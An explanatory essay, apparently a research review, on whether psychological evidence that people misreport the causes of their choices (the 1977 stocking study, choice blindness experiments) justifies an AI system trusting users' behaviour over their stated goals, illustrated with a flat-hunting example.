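# Limits of introspective access as a reason to discount people's stated goals

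## Why misreported reasons might count against stated goals

Suppose a person looking for a flat tells an AI assistant that a quiet street matters most. Over the next two weeks, they shortlist several flats, most of them a few doors from bars and music venues. The assistant now has conflicting evidence about what the person wants. It can keep searching for quiet streets, or it can treat the shortlist as the better guide and look for more flats near the nightlife.

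Some psychological experiments seem to support discounting people's stated goals. Subjects sincerely explained what they had just done, but they named factors that had played no part and left out ones that had. If people know so little about why they choose, perhaps they also know little about what they want, and an assistant should attend to what they do. Whether that follows depends on whether the experiments measured people's knowledge of goals such as wanting a quiet street.

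The question has become practical because assistants now read both what people say they want and records of what they do. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google began letting AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, read information about users' spending, with access to their stored files to follow within weeks. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes a model that looks up past restaurant reservations "to understand what you love". This design treats past behavior as a sign of what a person loves.

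Google also admits that Gemini can draw the wrong conclusion from a user's data. Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), the Google post that announced the link between Gemini and a user's other Google apps, describes a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may infer that the user loves golf, when in fact the user goes there out of love for a son. The user can correct this by telling Gemini "I don't like golf". Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user corrects AI Mode by saying "I'm no longer a vegetarian".

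Few people would object to following the stated goal in the vegetarian and golf cases. The vegetarian's old orders are out of date, and the golf photos never showed why the user went to the course. The flat-hunter's case is harder because the shortlist came after the statement, and shortlisting a flat is about as strong a sign of wanting it as a click can be. An assistant that wrongly trusts the statement fills the page with flats the person scrolls past, while one that wrongly trusts the shortlist overrules a plain instruction. Because the assistant also picks which flats the person sees next, later clicks will then partly reflect its own guess.

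### Four things people say about themselves

The flat-hunter might say any of the following:

- "I want a quiet street." This is a stated goal: what a person says they want or are trying to achieve.
- "I shortlisted that one because of the kitchen." This is a reason report: a person's account of why they chose or acted as they did.
- "I'm usually in bed by eleven." This describes a habit.
- "I'll go out less once I've moved." This is a prediction.

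These self-reports need different checks. A phone log would mostly settle the claim about bedtime, and researchers can check the prediction by waiting. The reason report is harder to check because researchers have to find out what the flat-hunter would have done had the kitchen been worse, which in practice means an experiment that varies the kitchen across many people. It isn't obvious what would count as a check on the stated goal at all. It could be the flat the person finally rents, how happy they are there a year later, or what they say after thinking it over. To score a self-report as accurate or inaccurate, researchers have to treat something as the truth, which is called the study's standard of correctness. Researchers using different standards can score the same honest answer differently.

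Ordinary speech also doesn't always separate these kinds of statement. "A quiet street matters most to me" can express a goal or describe how the speaker compares flats. The second is a claim about an attribute weight, meaning how much one feature of the options, such as price or size, counts in a person's choice. Researchers can test such claims. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discuss studies in which stockbrokers judged stocks from indicators such as growth potential and earnings ratio, then stated how heavily they had relied on each. The researchers compared these stated weights with the actual weights, which they calculated by regression, a statistical fit of each broker's judgments to the indicators. An earlier review had found serious discrepancies throughout, but Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies found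 at least some agreement.

They did not take the agreement as a sign of self-knowledge, because a broker might simply remember what brokers learn in training. As a control, they proposed asking the broker what weights the broker at the next desk uses, and checking whether that answer predicts the first broker's judgments as well as their own stated weights do. A similar control, the observer comparison, tests whether outsiders with the same visible information explain a person's choice as well as the person does. If they do, the person's own explanation need not depend on anything private.

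The assistant would infer from the shortlist what economists call a revealed preference, one shown by choices rather than words. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which borrows the distinction to study language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences come from behaviour under constraints and trade-offs. The flat-hunter faces constraints too. Flats near bars may be cheaper, closer to work, or the only ones free that month. The assistant can infer a liking for nightlife only by assuming which of these factors shaped the shortlist.

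Socially desirable answers raise a different problem. Someone might say "quiet" to sound like a responsible tenant, and an assistant would have reason to discount that answer because the speaker wasn't being candid. The argument from introspection concerns sincere speakers, so we can assume that the flat-hunter means every word and ask only what they know. This makes the problem harder in one respect, because an assistant could coax the truth out of someone who is shading it, but a sincere person who doesn't know has no better answer to give.

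People can be sincere and still deceive themselves. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) review the evidence that people push unwelcome thoughts out of mind and find it patchy for repression in the full Freudian sense. They think a more pervasive limit is the mind's structure, which closes much of the mind to conscious inspection, however willing the person is to look.

### The argument for discounting

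The dispute is about introspective access, which is knowledge of one's own mental states or processes that does not depend on observing oneself from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* contrasts two ways people might learn about their own minds. The first is how they learn about anyone else's, such as by reading psychology or noting patterns in past behaviour. The second is a way that most people suppose is available only to them. A flat-hunter who scrolls back through the shortlist and concludes "I must like busy streets" has used the first method, and the assistant could have done the same.

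The case for trusting the shortlist over the stated goal then runs in five steps:

1. People often misreport the causes of their choices.
2. So they lack introspective access to what drives them.
3. A stated goal is a report on what drives the speaker.
4. So stated goals are weak evidence of what people want.
5. Behaviour does not depend on introspection, so it deserves more weight.

Evidence for step 1 dates back to at least 1931, when the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. When they ran out of ideas, Maier wandered past and set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. When Maier asked how they had thought of this, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." Even under persistent questioning, slightly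 less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. For the rest, the cord seems to have been an unnoticed influence, which is something that affects a person's choice without the person realising it.

Maier also showed some people a different hint first, a weight twirled on a cord, which he had found to be no help. In Nisbett and Wilson's retelling, all of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any role. This is an example of confabulation, a sincere but false or ungrounded explanation of one's own choice or behaviour.

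Step 2 is the inference that people make errors like these because they lack introspective access to why they acted. Nisbett and Wilson, who in one experiment asked passers-by to explain their choice of stockings, proposed that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as a bystander might, rather than by remembering the process. People can still be right quite often. Someone who has just been hit by a stranger will correctly say why they dislike the stranger, because the true cause is also the obvious one. The inference is still disputed nearly fifty years later. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the stocking case, argues that sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

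Steps 1 and 2 are about causes. Step 3 brings in goals, and Nisbett and Wilson did not take it. They counted a person's emotions, evaluations and plans among the things that person knows better than observers do. Other readers have been less careful about this distinction, or have had reasons to set it aside. In *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, Schilbach (2020) sums up the 1977 paper as telling us "that we have no idea" about the processes behind our choices, then goes on to discuss people's "incomplete access to preferences". Wilson and Dunn list evaluation, emotion and motivation among the processes that run outside awareness. If motives are hidden in the same way as the processes behind judgment, then "I want a quiet street" starts to look like another guess about something the speaker can't observe.

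Schilbach's slides also contain a related argument that is easy to confuse with this one. Business students first said whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16.09 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the highest offered $55.64. One reading is that the students had no settled valuation, which is a different problem from having one but lacking introspective access to it. Their answers could also commit them to a real purchase, so if the result casts doubt on stated preferences, it also casts doubt on preferences inferred from purchases.

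The conclusion in step 4 already guides the design of some personal AI systems. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of having users write a full account of themselves for their assistant, partly because users "often struggle with articulating their needs or motivations even when asked". Their system observes what people do on a computer and repeatedly groups the observations into broader inferences about motive. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave these inferences a higher average score for depth than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37), but a somewhat lower one for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). In a second test with 12 people, whose computer use the system had followed for at least four days, actions based on the inferences were significantly better at meeting underlying needs.

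But in Zhao and colleagues' leading example, a student's behaviour is misleading when taken alone, and observing her helps serve her stated goal. She has ChatGPT do her homework, though she has said she wants to learn. A system that copied her behaviour would do more of the homework, whereas theirs infers that too many commitments are crowding out learning.

Step 5 claims that behaviour is better evidence than words, which doesn't follow merely from words being weak evidence. Its defenders have in mind cases like one Wilson and Dunn describe. After a long run, joggers say that a hill is steeper than they would have said when fresh, but they are still accurate when they tilt a board to match its slope. By this argument, an assistant should treat the shortlist like the tilted board, as more accurate than what the person says. However, the board's angle can be checked against the hill's measured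 slope, and there is no obvious equivalent for checking the shortlist.

Several researchers who study algorithms doubt that choices show preferences so clearly. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that algorithms that learn from behaviour fail to reflect what users prefer whenever psychological biases affect users' decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself accordingly, on the assumption that eating patterns show preferences. Recommender systems rely on the same assumption, but people can click mindlessly, as they point out. How much weight a shortlist deserves depends partly on how often people who do want quiet would shortlist such flats anyway.

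Six groups of experiments are relevant to the argument, but none tests all of it. The stocking study and research on choice blindness both address steps 1 and 2, which concern whether people misreport causes and whether their errors show a lack of access. In choice blindness, people fail to report that an experimenter has handed them an option they did not choose, and they often give reasons for choosing it. Experiments with homes and films address step 2 more directly by measuring how well people know how much each attribute influenced their choices.

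Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, test the link from causes to goals by comparing what people said mattered to them in an AI's responses with the ratings the same people gave. This comparison bears on step 3, the claim that a stated goal reports what drives the speaker, and on step 4, the claim that it is weak evidence. Research on social media feeds tests step 5 by comparing clicks with what users say they want to see. Studies of risk-taking and self-control test the same step by comparing questionnaires with behavioural tasks.

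## The 1977 stocking experiment and what its authors claimed

Nisbett and Wilson ran the stocking study in a shop, presenting it as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair at the right-hand end almost four times as often as the one at the left-hand end. In their 1977 paper, they reported only that ratio, not the share of people who picked each pair.

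When the interviewers then asked people why they had chosen as they did, nobody mentioned position. Asked directly whether it might have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard the question or that the interviewer was mad.

The researchers found the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to sway people's choices with the smell of the garments. They found it again in a companion study where 378 people judged four nightgowns. The stocking study is clearer evidence of the effect, because the nightgowns differed from one another and people may have had good reason to prefer the one on the right.

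Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people in the stocking study might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. If so, some of them were hiding what they knew, and the study shows less about introspective access than its reputation suggests.

### Detergent brands and a job applicant

Embarrassment is a less likely explanation in another of the paper's studies, in which 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Nisbett and Wilson expected some pairs to influence later answers, so that students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, would be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they raised the share of students giving the target answer from 10% to 20%.

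The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these reports reflected real awareness. For each target word, they estimated how many students the cue had really influenced by subtracting the number who gave the word without the cue from the number who gave it with the cue. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more students reported one than the cue had probably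 affected.

We can learn little about any one student from the same subtraction. If 20 in 100 students say "Tide" with the cue and 10 in 100 without it, roughly half of those who said "Tide" with the cue would have said it anyway, and nobody can tell which half. "My mother uses Tide" may be a true explanation for some of them.

People also made the opposite mistake of blaming things that had made no difference. In a study of reactions to a documentary, some students watched while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of these students said it had lowered at least one rating.

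Nisbett and Wilson also described the word-pair study to outsiders, whose guesses about which cues would work tended to agree with the students' own reports. Other psychologists had already asked outsiders for such predictions, but the paper's main test comparing participants' reports with observers' guesses is a study by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read the application file of a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described her as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant in four ways, and then said how much each of the five factors had influenced each judgment. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered general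 questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for that person.

The researchers measured each detail's real effect by comparing the judgments of readers who had seen it with those of readers who had not. They then calculated how closely the readers' reports followed the real effects and the observers' guesses. In the table, 1 means two sets of values followed the same pattern exactly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

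| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew very well what had shaped their judgments of intelligence, but the observers did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups had almost no idea what had shaped the readers' other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that researchers should stop treating a correct report as proof of awareness. To count as proof, a report would have to be more accurate than one an observer could give from a general description.

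### Where the reasons come from

The close match between readers and observers supports Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. On their account, both groups relied on the same theories about causes, which people mostly share with those around them.

Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light changed. Others are common assumptions, such as that someone is pleased because they were given flowers. A few come from personal observation, such as a golfer noticing that they are grouchy after a bad round. The best example is someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that this person asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, thought of a sensible answer, and then quickly checked that their worst enemies weren't there.

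When the theory fits the case, the person's answer is correct, even though they have observed nothing about their own mind. Most people have clear and fairly accurate ideas about what makes someone seem intelligent, so both groups did well on that judgment. But they have no theory that expecting to meet a stranger makes the stranger seem nicer, an effect other psychologists had found.

The account also predicts that people will overlook causes that seem too trivial or too odd to be reasons, including the order in which they saw the options, a contrast with the previous option, or something that failed to happen. It predicts that they will look for causes as large as the effect, too. Insomniacs tended to blame stress or chronic anxiety and to overlook an overheated room or exercise just before bed. A delay should make these errors worse, because people forget what was present at the time and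 fall back on stock explanations.

An assistant that guesses at a user's reasons from general knowledge about people is in the same position as Nisbett and Bellows's observers. If the theory is right, its guesses should be about as accurate as the user's own explanations. To do better, the assistant would need evidence about causes that the user doesn't have, such as records of how the user's choices changed when only one feature varied.

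### What people know better than observers

Near the end of the paper, Nisbett and Wilson ask why we are so convinced that we can see our own reasons. Part of their answer is that we do know a great deal about ourselves that others don't, and we mistake this for knowledge of our mental processes. As examples of what we know, they list our history, what we are attending to and sensing, and our emotions, evaluations and plans.

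Nisbett and Wilson even allow that private knowledge can improve a person's account of causes. Someone may know that they did not have a particular intention, while an observer without this information wrongly assumes that they did. The golf photos in Google's example fit this description well.

The passage is a serious problem for anyone who cites the paper as a reason to discount stated goals. The argument needs step 3, the claim that a stated goal is a report on what drives the speaker, so that errors about causes carry over to goals. But wanting a quiet street is an evaluation, or part of a plan, and Nisbett and Wilson put both among the things people know best. On their account, the assistant, as an observer, would know less about these than the person does.

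However, the concession is weaker than it looks, because it rests on what most psychologists and philosophers would say, and none of the paper's experiments test it. People can also be more accurate about themselves than an observer is and still be quite inaccurate.

Some of the studies Nisbett and Wilson review even seem to count against it. In one, people who feared snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a steady heartbeat they believed was their own. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but when asked, they reported no change in their fear of snakes. They may have become less afraid without knowing it, or they may have been just as afraid and gone closer for some other reason.

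In another of these studies, Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later they put students who agreed about busing into small groups, each with a well-prepared confederate who argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, warning that they would check the answers against the record. The students who had turned against busing remembered having opposed it all along.

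As far as anyone can tell, these students knew what they thought when asked. They were wrong about what they had thought two weeks earlier, and wrongly believed that their views had not changed. This suggests trusting a person's current statement of a goal more than their memory of an old one, and keeping a record of what they said before. It also shows that an unnoticed influence can change an evaluation itself, not only the choices that follow from it.

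### Objections to the experiments

Smith and Miller objected in a 1978 reply that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute. There are some grounds for this complaint in the 1977 paper. Nisbett and Wilson's test of awareness is whether people explain their own behavior more accurately than observers do. But they also say that people who pass this test are drawing on private facts, such as knowing that they have always loathed strangers who slap them on the back, and still have no access to the process, so it isn't clear what result would have counted as access.

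Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from the job applicant study, they found what they call clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes. They suggested that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

The job applicant data are also limited because the correlations compare group averages across just five details, and each woman read only one version of the file. If the spilled coffee annoyed one reader far more than the others, she might have known this about herself, but comparing the average reader with the average observer would not reveal it. An assistant needs to know about such individual differences because it is trying to work out what one user wants, and it already has a fair idea of what people want in general.

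Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that the results could reflect demand characteristics, cues that lead people to give the answer they think the experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged this possibility for the studies in which the supposed influence had no effect. For example, if an experimenter apologises for the noise of a saw and asks whether it affected you, you might say yes out of politeness. Adair and Spinner also thought the comparison with observers was confounded, because two groups can agree without reaching their answers in the same way. A person who remembers what happened and a person who guesses well will give the same answer. This objection has some force for the judgments of intelligence, where both groups were right, but much less for the judgments of liking, where the groups agreed but were both wrong.

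The most constructive reply, Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), set out a model of when people's reports are reliable. People can report what they were paying attention to if it is still in short-term memory, which other mental work can clear within seconds. The best reports therefore come from people who think aloud as they go, or who describe a particular episode as soon as it ends. When the information was never in memory, people infer an answer, and false explanations come from these inferences.

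Ericsson and Simon argued that most of the studies in the 1977 paper broke these conditions. In one, the experimenter told each person that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why. This invites speculation, and the person couldn't have remembered the answer anyway, because they had never compared themselves with the other group. Ericsson and Simon also thought the questions usually came too late, whereas Nisbett and Wilson say they often came within seconds. Nisbett and Wilson seem to be right about the timing in the stocking study, at least, since the interviewers asked for reasons as soon as people announced their choice.

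Under better conditions, what people say can match what they do very closely. Ericsson and Simon describe a card-sorting experiment in which people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is close to the easiest possible test, because people were following a simple rule they had just put into words. Ericsson and Simon also return to Maier's two-cord experiment and point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned his hint. The people who left it out had reached the answer all at once.

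The two sides disagree less about goals than their reputations suggest. Ericsson and Simon quote the passage about emotions, evaluations and plans, and say that, on their model, people should be able to report exactly these things. But they also warn that the motives and reasons behind many activities may not be available to the person directly, or at all. How far to trust a stated goal then depends a good deal on whether the person already had it in mind. Someone who has lain awake for months listening to traffic is in a better position to say that they want a quiet street than someone who had never thought about it until an assistant asked.

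Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, thought that both sides had overlooked the most promising kind of report. He trained people to describe what they were experiencing when a beeper went off, and deliberately never asked them why. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves said that interrupting people mid-process, and coaching them beforehand, might produce accurate reports. Hurlburt took this to mean that his method was exempt from their conclusions. But the exemption covers only descriptions of experience, not people's reports of their reasons.

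Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a different objection. They argue that a test of awareness has to ask about whatever drove the choice, and that the question about position may not have done so. People may have looked at the stockings from left to right, switching to the next pair each time if it was as good as the last. With identical stockings, this rule leads to the right-hand end. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers have a habit of holding off on the first things they see. Someone following such a rule could honestly deny that position mattered to them.

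However, nobody reported following this rule. A philosopher who broadly agreed with Newell and Shanks raises this difficulty in a commentary on their article, and suggests that the study practically invited people to confabulate. No pair was better than any other, so any reason a person gave was bound to be wrong. The philosopher compares this to testing colour vision in the dark and concluding that people are bad at judging colours. Introspection might work well when there is a reason to find, but to test this, an experimenter must know the person's reason, which is hard to arrange. A 2025 observer comparison, on choices of homes and films, comes closer to such a test because those options differ.

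The comparison with colour vision is a good reason not to generalise from identical stockings to every choice people make, but it doesn't remove the worry completely. People in the dark usually know that they can't see well, whereas the shoppers gave reasons without noticing that they had no basis for them. Real shoppers also often choose between nearly equal options, and an assistant that hears "I liked the kitchen" can't tell from the words alone whether the kitchen affected the choice.

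Other commentators thought Newell and Shanks had gone too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the questions researchers use to test awareness, but argue that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research has not established an intelligent unconscious that makes our decisions for us, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. This middle position fits the stocking experiment well. Something about the layout affected what people chose, but we needn't suppose that a hidden part of their minds wanted the pair on the right.

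*Telling Just What We Know* defends introspection in another way, by narrowing what it is supposed to reveal. On this view, a shopper might be aware of the decision process, comparing the pairs and settling on one, without being aware that the layout, a cause of that process, was biasing the comparison. The article also says sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. An interviewer who asks "why?" after the event is likely to get one of these. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't make people's reports of their reasons reliable. If introspection could never reveal causes, people who explain their choices are still guessing.

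Some of the evidence that the basic pattern holds up comes from Wilson and Nisbett themselves, so it is not independent replication. In 1978 they reported four experiments of the same design, in which people again overlooked things that had affected them substantially and credited things that had made little or no difference. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

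### What the choices alone would suggest

Suppose the 52 people had bought the stockings they picked, and an assistant had only the sales records. If the records listed each pair's place on the table, the assistant would infer a taste for right-hand stockings. If they listed only product codes, and the same pair had always been on the right, the assistant would infer that this pair was the favourite. It might then recommend that pair to everyone, or put it in the best spot next time and treat the resulting sales as more evidence of its popularity.

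The shoppers were trying to pick the best pair of stockings, and would have said so. The interviewers had given them this goal, so the study doesn't test how well people know the goals they set themselves. But it does show that a person can be right about what they are trying to do and wrong about why they chose a particular option. An assistant can be misled by the record of such choices as well as by the person's explanation, because the stockings' position affected what the shoppers chose and they left it out of their explanations.

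Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who knew about position effects would try to overcome them. They said the same about the effect Latané and Darley found in their experiments, that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. Latané and Darley's subjects wrongly insisted that the other people had made no difference to them. But an observer who saw one of them sit still while a stranger seemed to be having a seizure would probably also be wrong to conclude that this person didn't care about others, because the same person would have been more likely to help if alone.

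The flat-hunter's shortlist could contain distortions of this kind. If the flats near bars came last on each page, and people tend to favour whatever they see last, some of those flats may be on the shortlist because of where they appeared. The user would struggle to detect this by introspection, but the assistant can check for it because it controls the order and can shuffle it. Influences that the assistant doesn't record, such as a friend's remark or a tiring day at work, are much harder to correct for.

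Not all unnoticed influences are distortions. The shortlisted flats might all have large windows, which the user never mentioned or thought about. If the assistant points this out, the user may be delighted and ask for more flats like them. They would probably not react this way on learning that they tend to pick whatever is at the bottom of the page. The assistant can tell which kind of influence it has found from the user's reaction, but not from the shortlist. That reaction is an evaluation, and Nisbett and Wilson thought people were better placed to report their evaluations than any observer.

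## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that some students in the word-pair study had explained their answers wrongly, but could not identify which ones. An experimenter can show that a particular person's reason is false by asking them to explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005).

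The experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter lays both cards face down and slides the chosen one across the table. The participant picks it up and, on some trials, has to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, each photograph has a second card hidden behind it showing the other woman's face. The experimenter slides across the card hidden behind the chosen photograph, while a sleeve covers the photograph itself. About two seconds after last seeing the face they chose, the participant is looking at the one they turned down, and the experimenter asks why they chose it.

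The team ran the experiment with 120 people and left out two who saw how the trick worked. The other 118 reported 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, counting any comment that something seemed to have gone wrong. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and then explained the trick. Anyone who said they had noticed something like it could pick out the faces they suspected. Counting every kind of detection, people caught no more than 26% of the swaps.

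Participants saw each pair of faces for two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time reported more swaps, but still no more than 27% at the time, even when the two faces looked quite different. Overall, the similarity of the faces did not affect how many swaps people reported. The researchers also described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who hadn't voiced any suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% thought they would have noticed.

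### The reasons people gave

Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the explanations from swapped and ordinary trials. After a swap, people didn't laugh more, say less, or fail to give a reason more often. They questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations.

Some of these explanations were certainly false. Someone who had picked a dark-haired woman might be handed a photograph of a blonde and praise her fair hair, which can't have been the reason for their choice. Other explanations must have come from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they chose her because she smiled. But many would have fitted either face. A person who says "nice eyes" may be remembering the first woman or describing the second, so the experiment doesn't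 show that everyone who missed a swap made up a reason on the spot.

For a 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues collected explanations from another 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. One participant said a woman they had turned down looked very kind and reminded them of a good friend. In one condition, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked follow-up questions to keep people talking for up to a minute, in case longer explanations of swapped choices sounded different. The team then compared word frequencies across 391 explanations and used a statistical method to measure how similar they were in meaning. They found very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices.

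The 2005 paper raises the possibility that people also confabulate their ordinary explanations, since these look the same as the ones they gave for choices they had not made. The similarity alone is weak support for this, because a mistaken witness can sound exactly like an accurate one, and that doesn't show that both are mistaken. But the similarity does mean that an assistant can't tell whether someone's stated reasons are accurate from how fluent or detailed they are.

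### Jam, moral questions and votes

Before the card trick, the same researchers had swapped abstract patterns on a computer screen, and people detected 19% of the swaps. Later studies tested choices that matter more outside a laboratory. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) lists several, including one in a supermarket where shoppers missed swaps of jams they had tasted and teas they had smelled.

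In another study, the experimenters altered people's answers to a survey about moral issues then being debated publicly in Sweden. Participants detected about half of the reversals. When they missed one, they sometimes argued for the opposite of the position they had just taken. The group also used false feedback to shift people's voting intentions a week before a national election.

The moral survey is harder to dismiss than the study of faces, because a choice between two strangers' photographs may matter little to people, but they are supposed to know where they stand on moral questions. Johansson and colleagues use the survey to challenge the view that choice blindness only happens when people have no real preference. They ask whether someone who holds that view would also say that half of the Swedish population has no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. Such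 a person probably wouldn't, but people can hold a view without holding it firmly, and an average across issues doesn't show whether the reversals people missed were on the questions they cared about most.

### Later choices follow the swap

The main experiment in the 2013 paper tested whether accepting a swap has a lasting effect. Forty people each chose between the faces in fifteen pairs, with three swaps per person. Whenever they had explained a choice, they rated both faces. They then chose between the same pairs again, without any swaps.

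People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. The figure was 82.5% when they had detected the swap and 43.8% when they had missed it, so after a missed swap they picked the face they had first rejected more often than not. The gap between detected and missed swaps may exaggerate the effect of missing one, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they barely preferred either face. The overall drop doesn't have this problem, since the experimenters assigned the swaps at random.

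At the end, people rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. In ordinary pairs, the face they had first chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the other. In swapped pairs, it scored only 0.2 points higher, mostly because the rejected face's rating had gone up.

People tend to like things more after seeing them for longer, and a swap gives them extra time with the rejected face. To test this explanation, the researchers had 20 people hold and look at one face from each of six pairs for ten seconds. Half the time it was the face they had rejected, but nobody pretended they had chosen it. When they chose again, they repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time after holding the rejected face and 88.3% after holding the preferred one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another 20 people, who went through real swaps, repeated their original choice 61.6% of the time after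 a swap and 83.3% of the time without one. The researchers concluded that extra exposure can't explain the change in preference. It probably can't explain all of it, but the experiment was too small to rule out that exposure contributed.

Johansson and colleagues think that people work out what they like partly from what they believe they chose. The flat-hunter learned in the same way by scrolling back through the shortlist, but in the experiment the researchers had falsified the record. An assistant that mistakenly tells a user "you liked this flat" could likewise lead the user to start liking similar flats. However, the experiment used only faces and followed people for only a single session.

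### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

All of these results depend on what people report. A participant might notice that the card is wrong but say nothing, perhaps because they think they misremembered or don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) call this covert detection in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*.

In 2013, Johansson and colleagues thought this very unlikely. They pointed out that people behave in much the same way after an unreported swap as after an ordinary trial. They also cited a study in preparation in which people's pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort, widened only when people detected a swap. In 2023, the same five researchers released a preprint that, according to Grassi and colleagues, shows pupils widening after unreported swaps too, although less than after reported ones. The five researchers attributed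 this to mental effort rather than awareness.

Grassi and colleagues ran two computer experiments to look for covert detection more directly. In the first, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and picked the one they thought had been rated more beautiful in a competition. On eight of the thirty trials, the screen then showed the photograph they had not picked. They looked at it for five seconds while a camera recorded their pupil size, and then explained their choice. The second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white faces, as in the original study.

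Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and gave everyone a sheet showing all the pairs, so that they could mark the ones they thought had been swapped. In the 2005 study, only people who said they had noticed something could do this.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people reported at once | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps people identified afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unreported swaps they identified afterwards | 83% | 29% |
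| Reported swaps they identified afterwards | 86% | 53% |
| Share of the pairs they marked that were real swaps | 90% | 65% |

In the experiment with photographs, participants who had not reported a swap when it happened were almost as good at identifying it later as those who had. Ten participants reported nothing during the experiment, yet later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of those ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants thought at first that they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had malfunctioned.

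Eight of the ten silent participants also said they had come up with reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. This matters because a person who knows they did not choose the picture and defends it anyway is playing along rather than confabulating, so their answer is not evidence about introspective access.

Pupils widened after unreported swaps in both experiments, and the researchers found no difference in widening between reported and unreported swaps. This is consistent with covert detection, but a wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed. For photographs, awareness is the more natural explanation, given the later identifications. The evidence for faces is much less clear. People failed to identify most of the swaps they hadn't reported, although their pupils had widened for these too. But they also forgot nearly half of the swaps they had pointed out aloud, so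 the memory test must have missed some that they noticed at the time.

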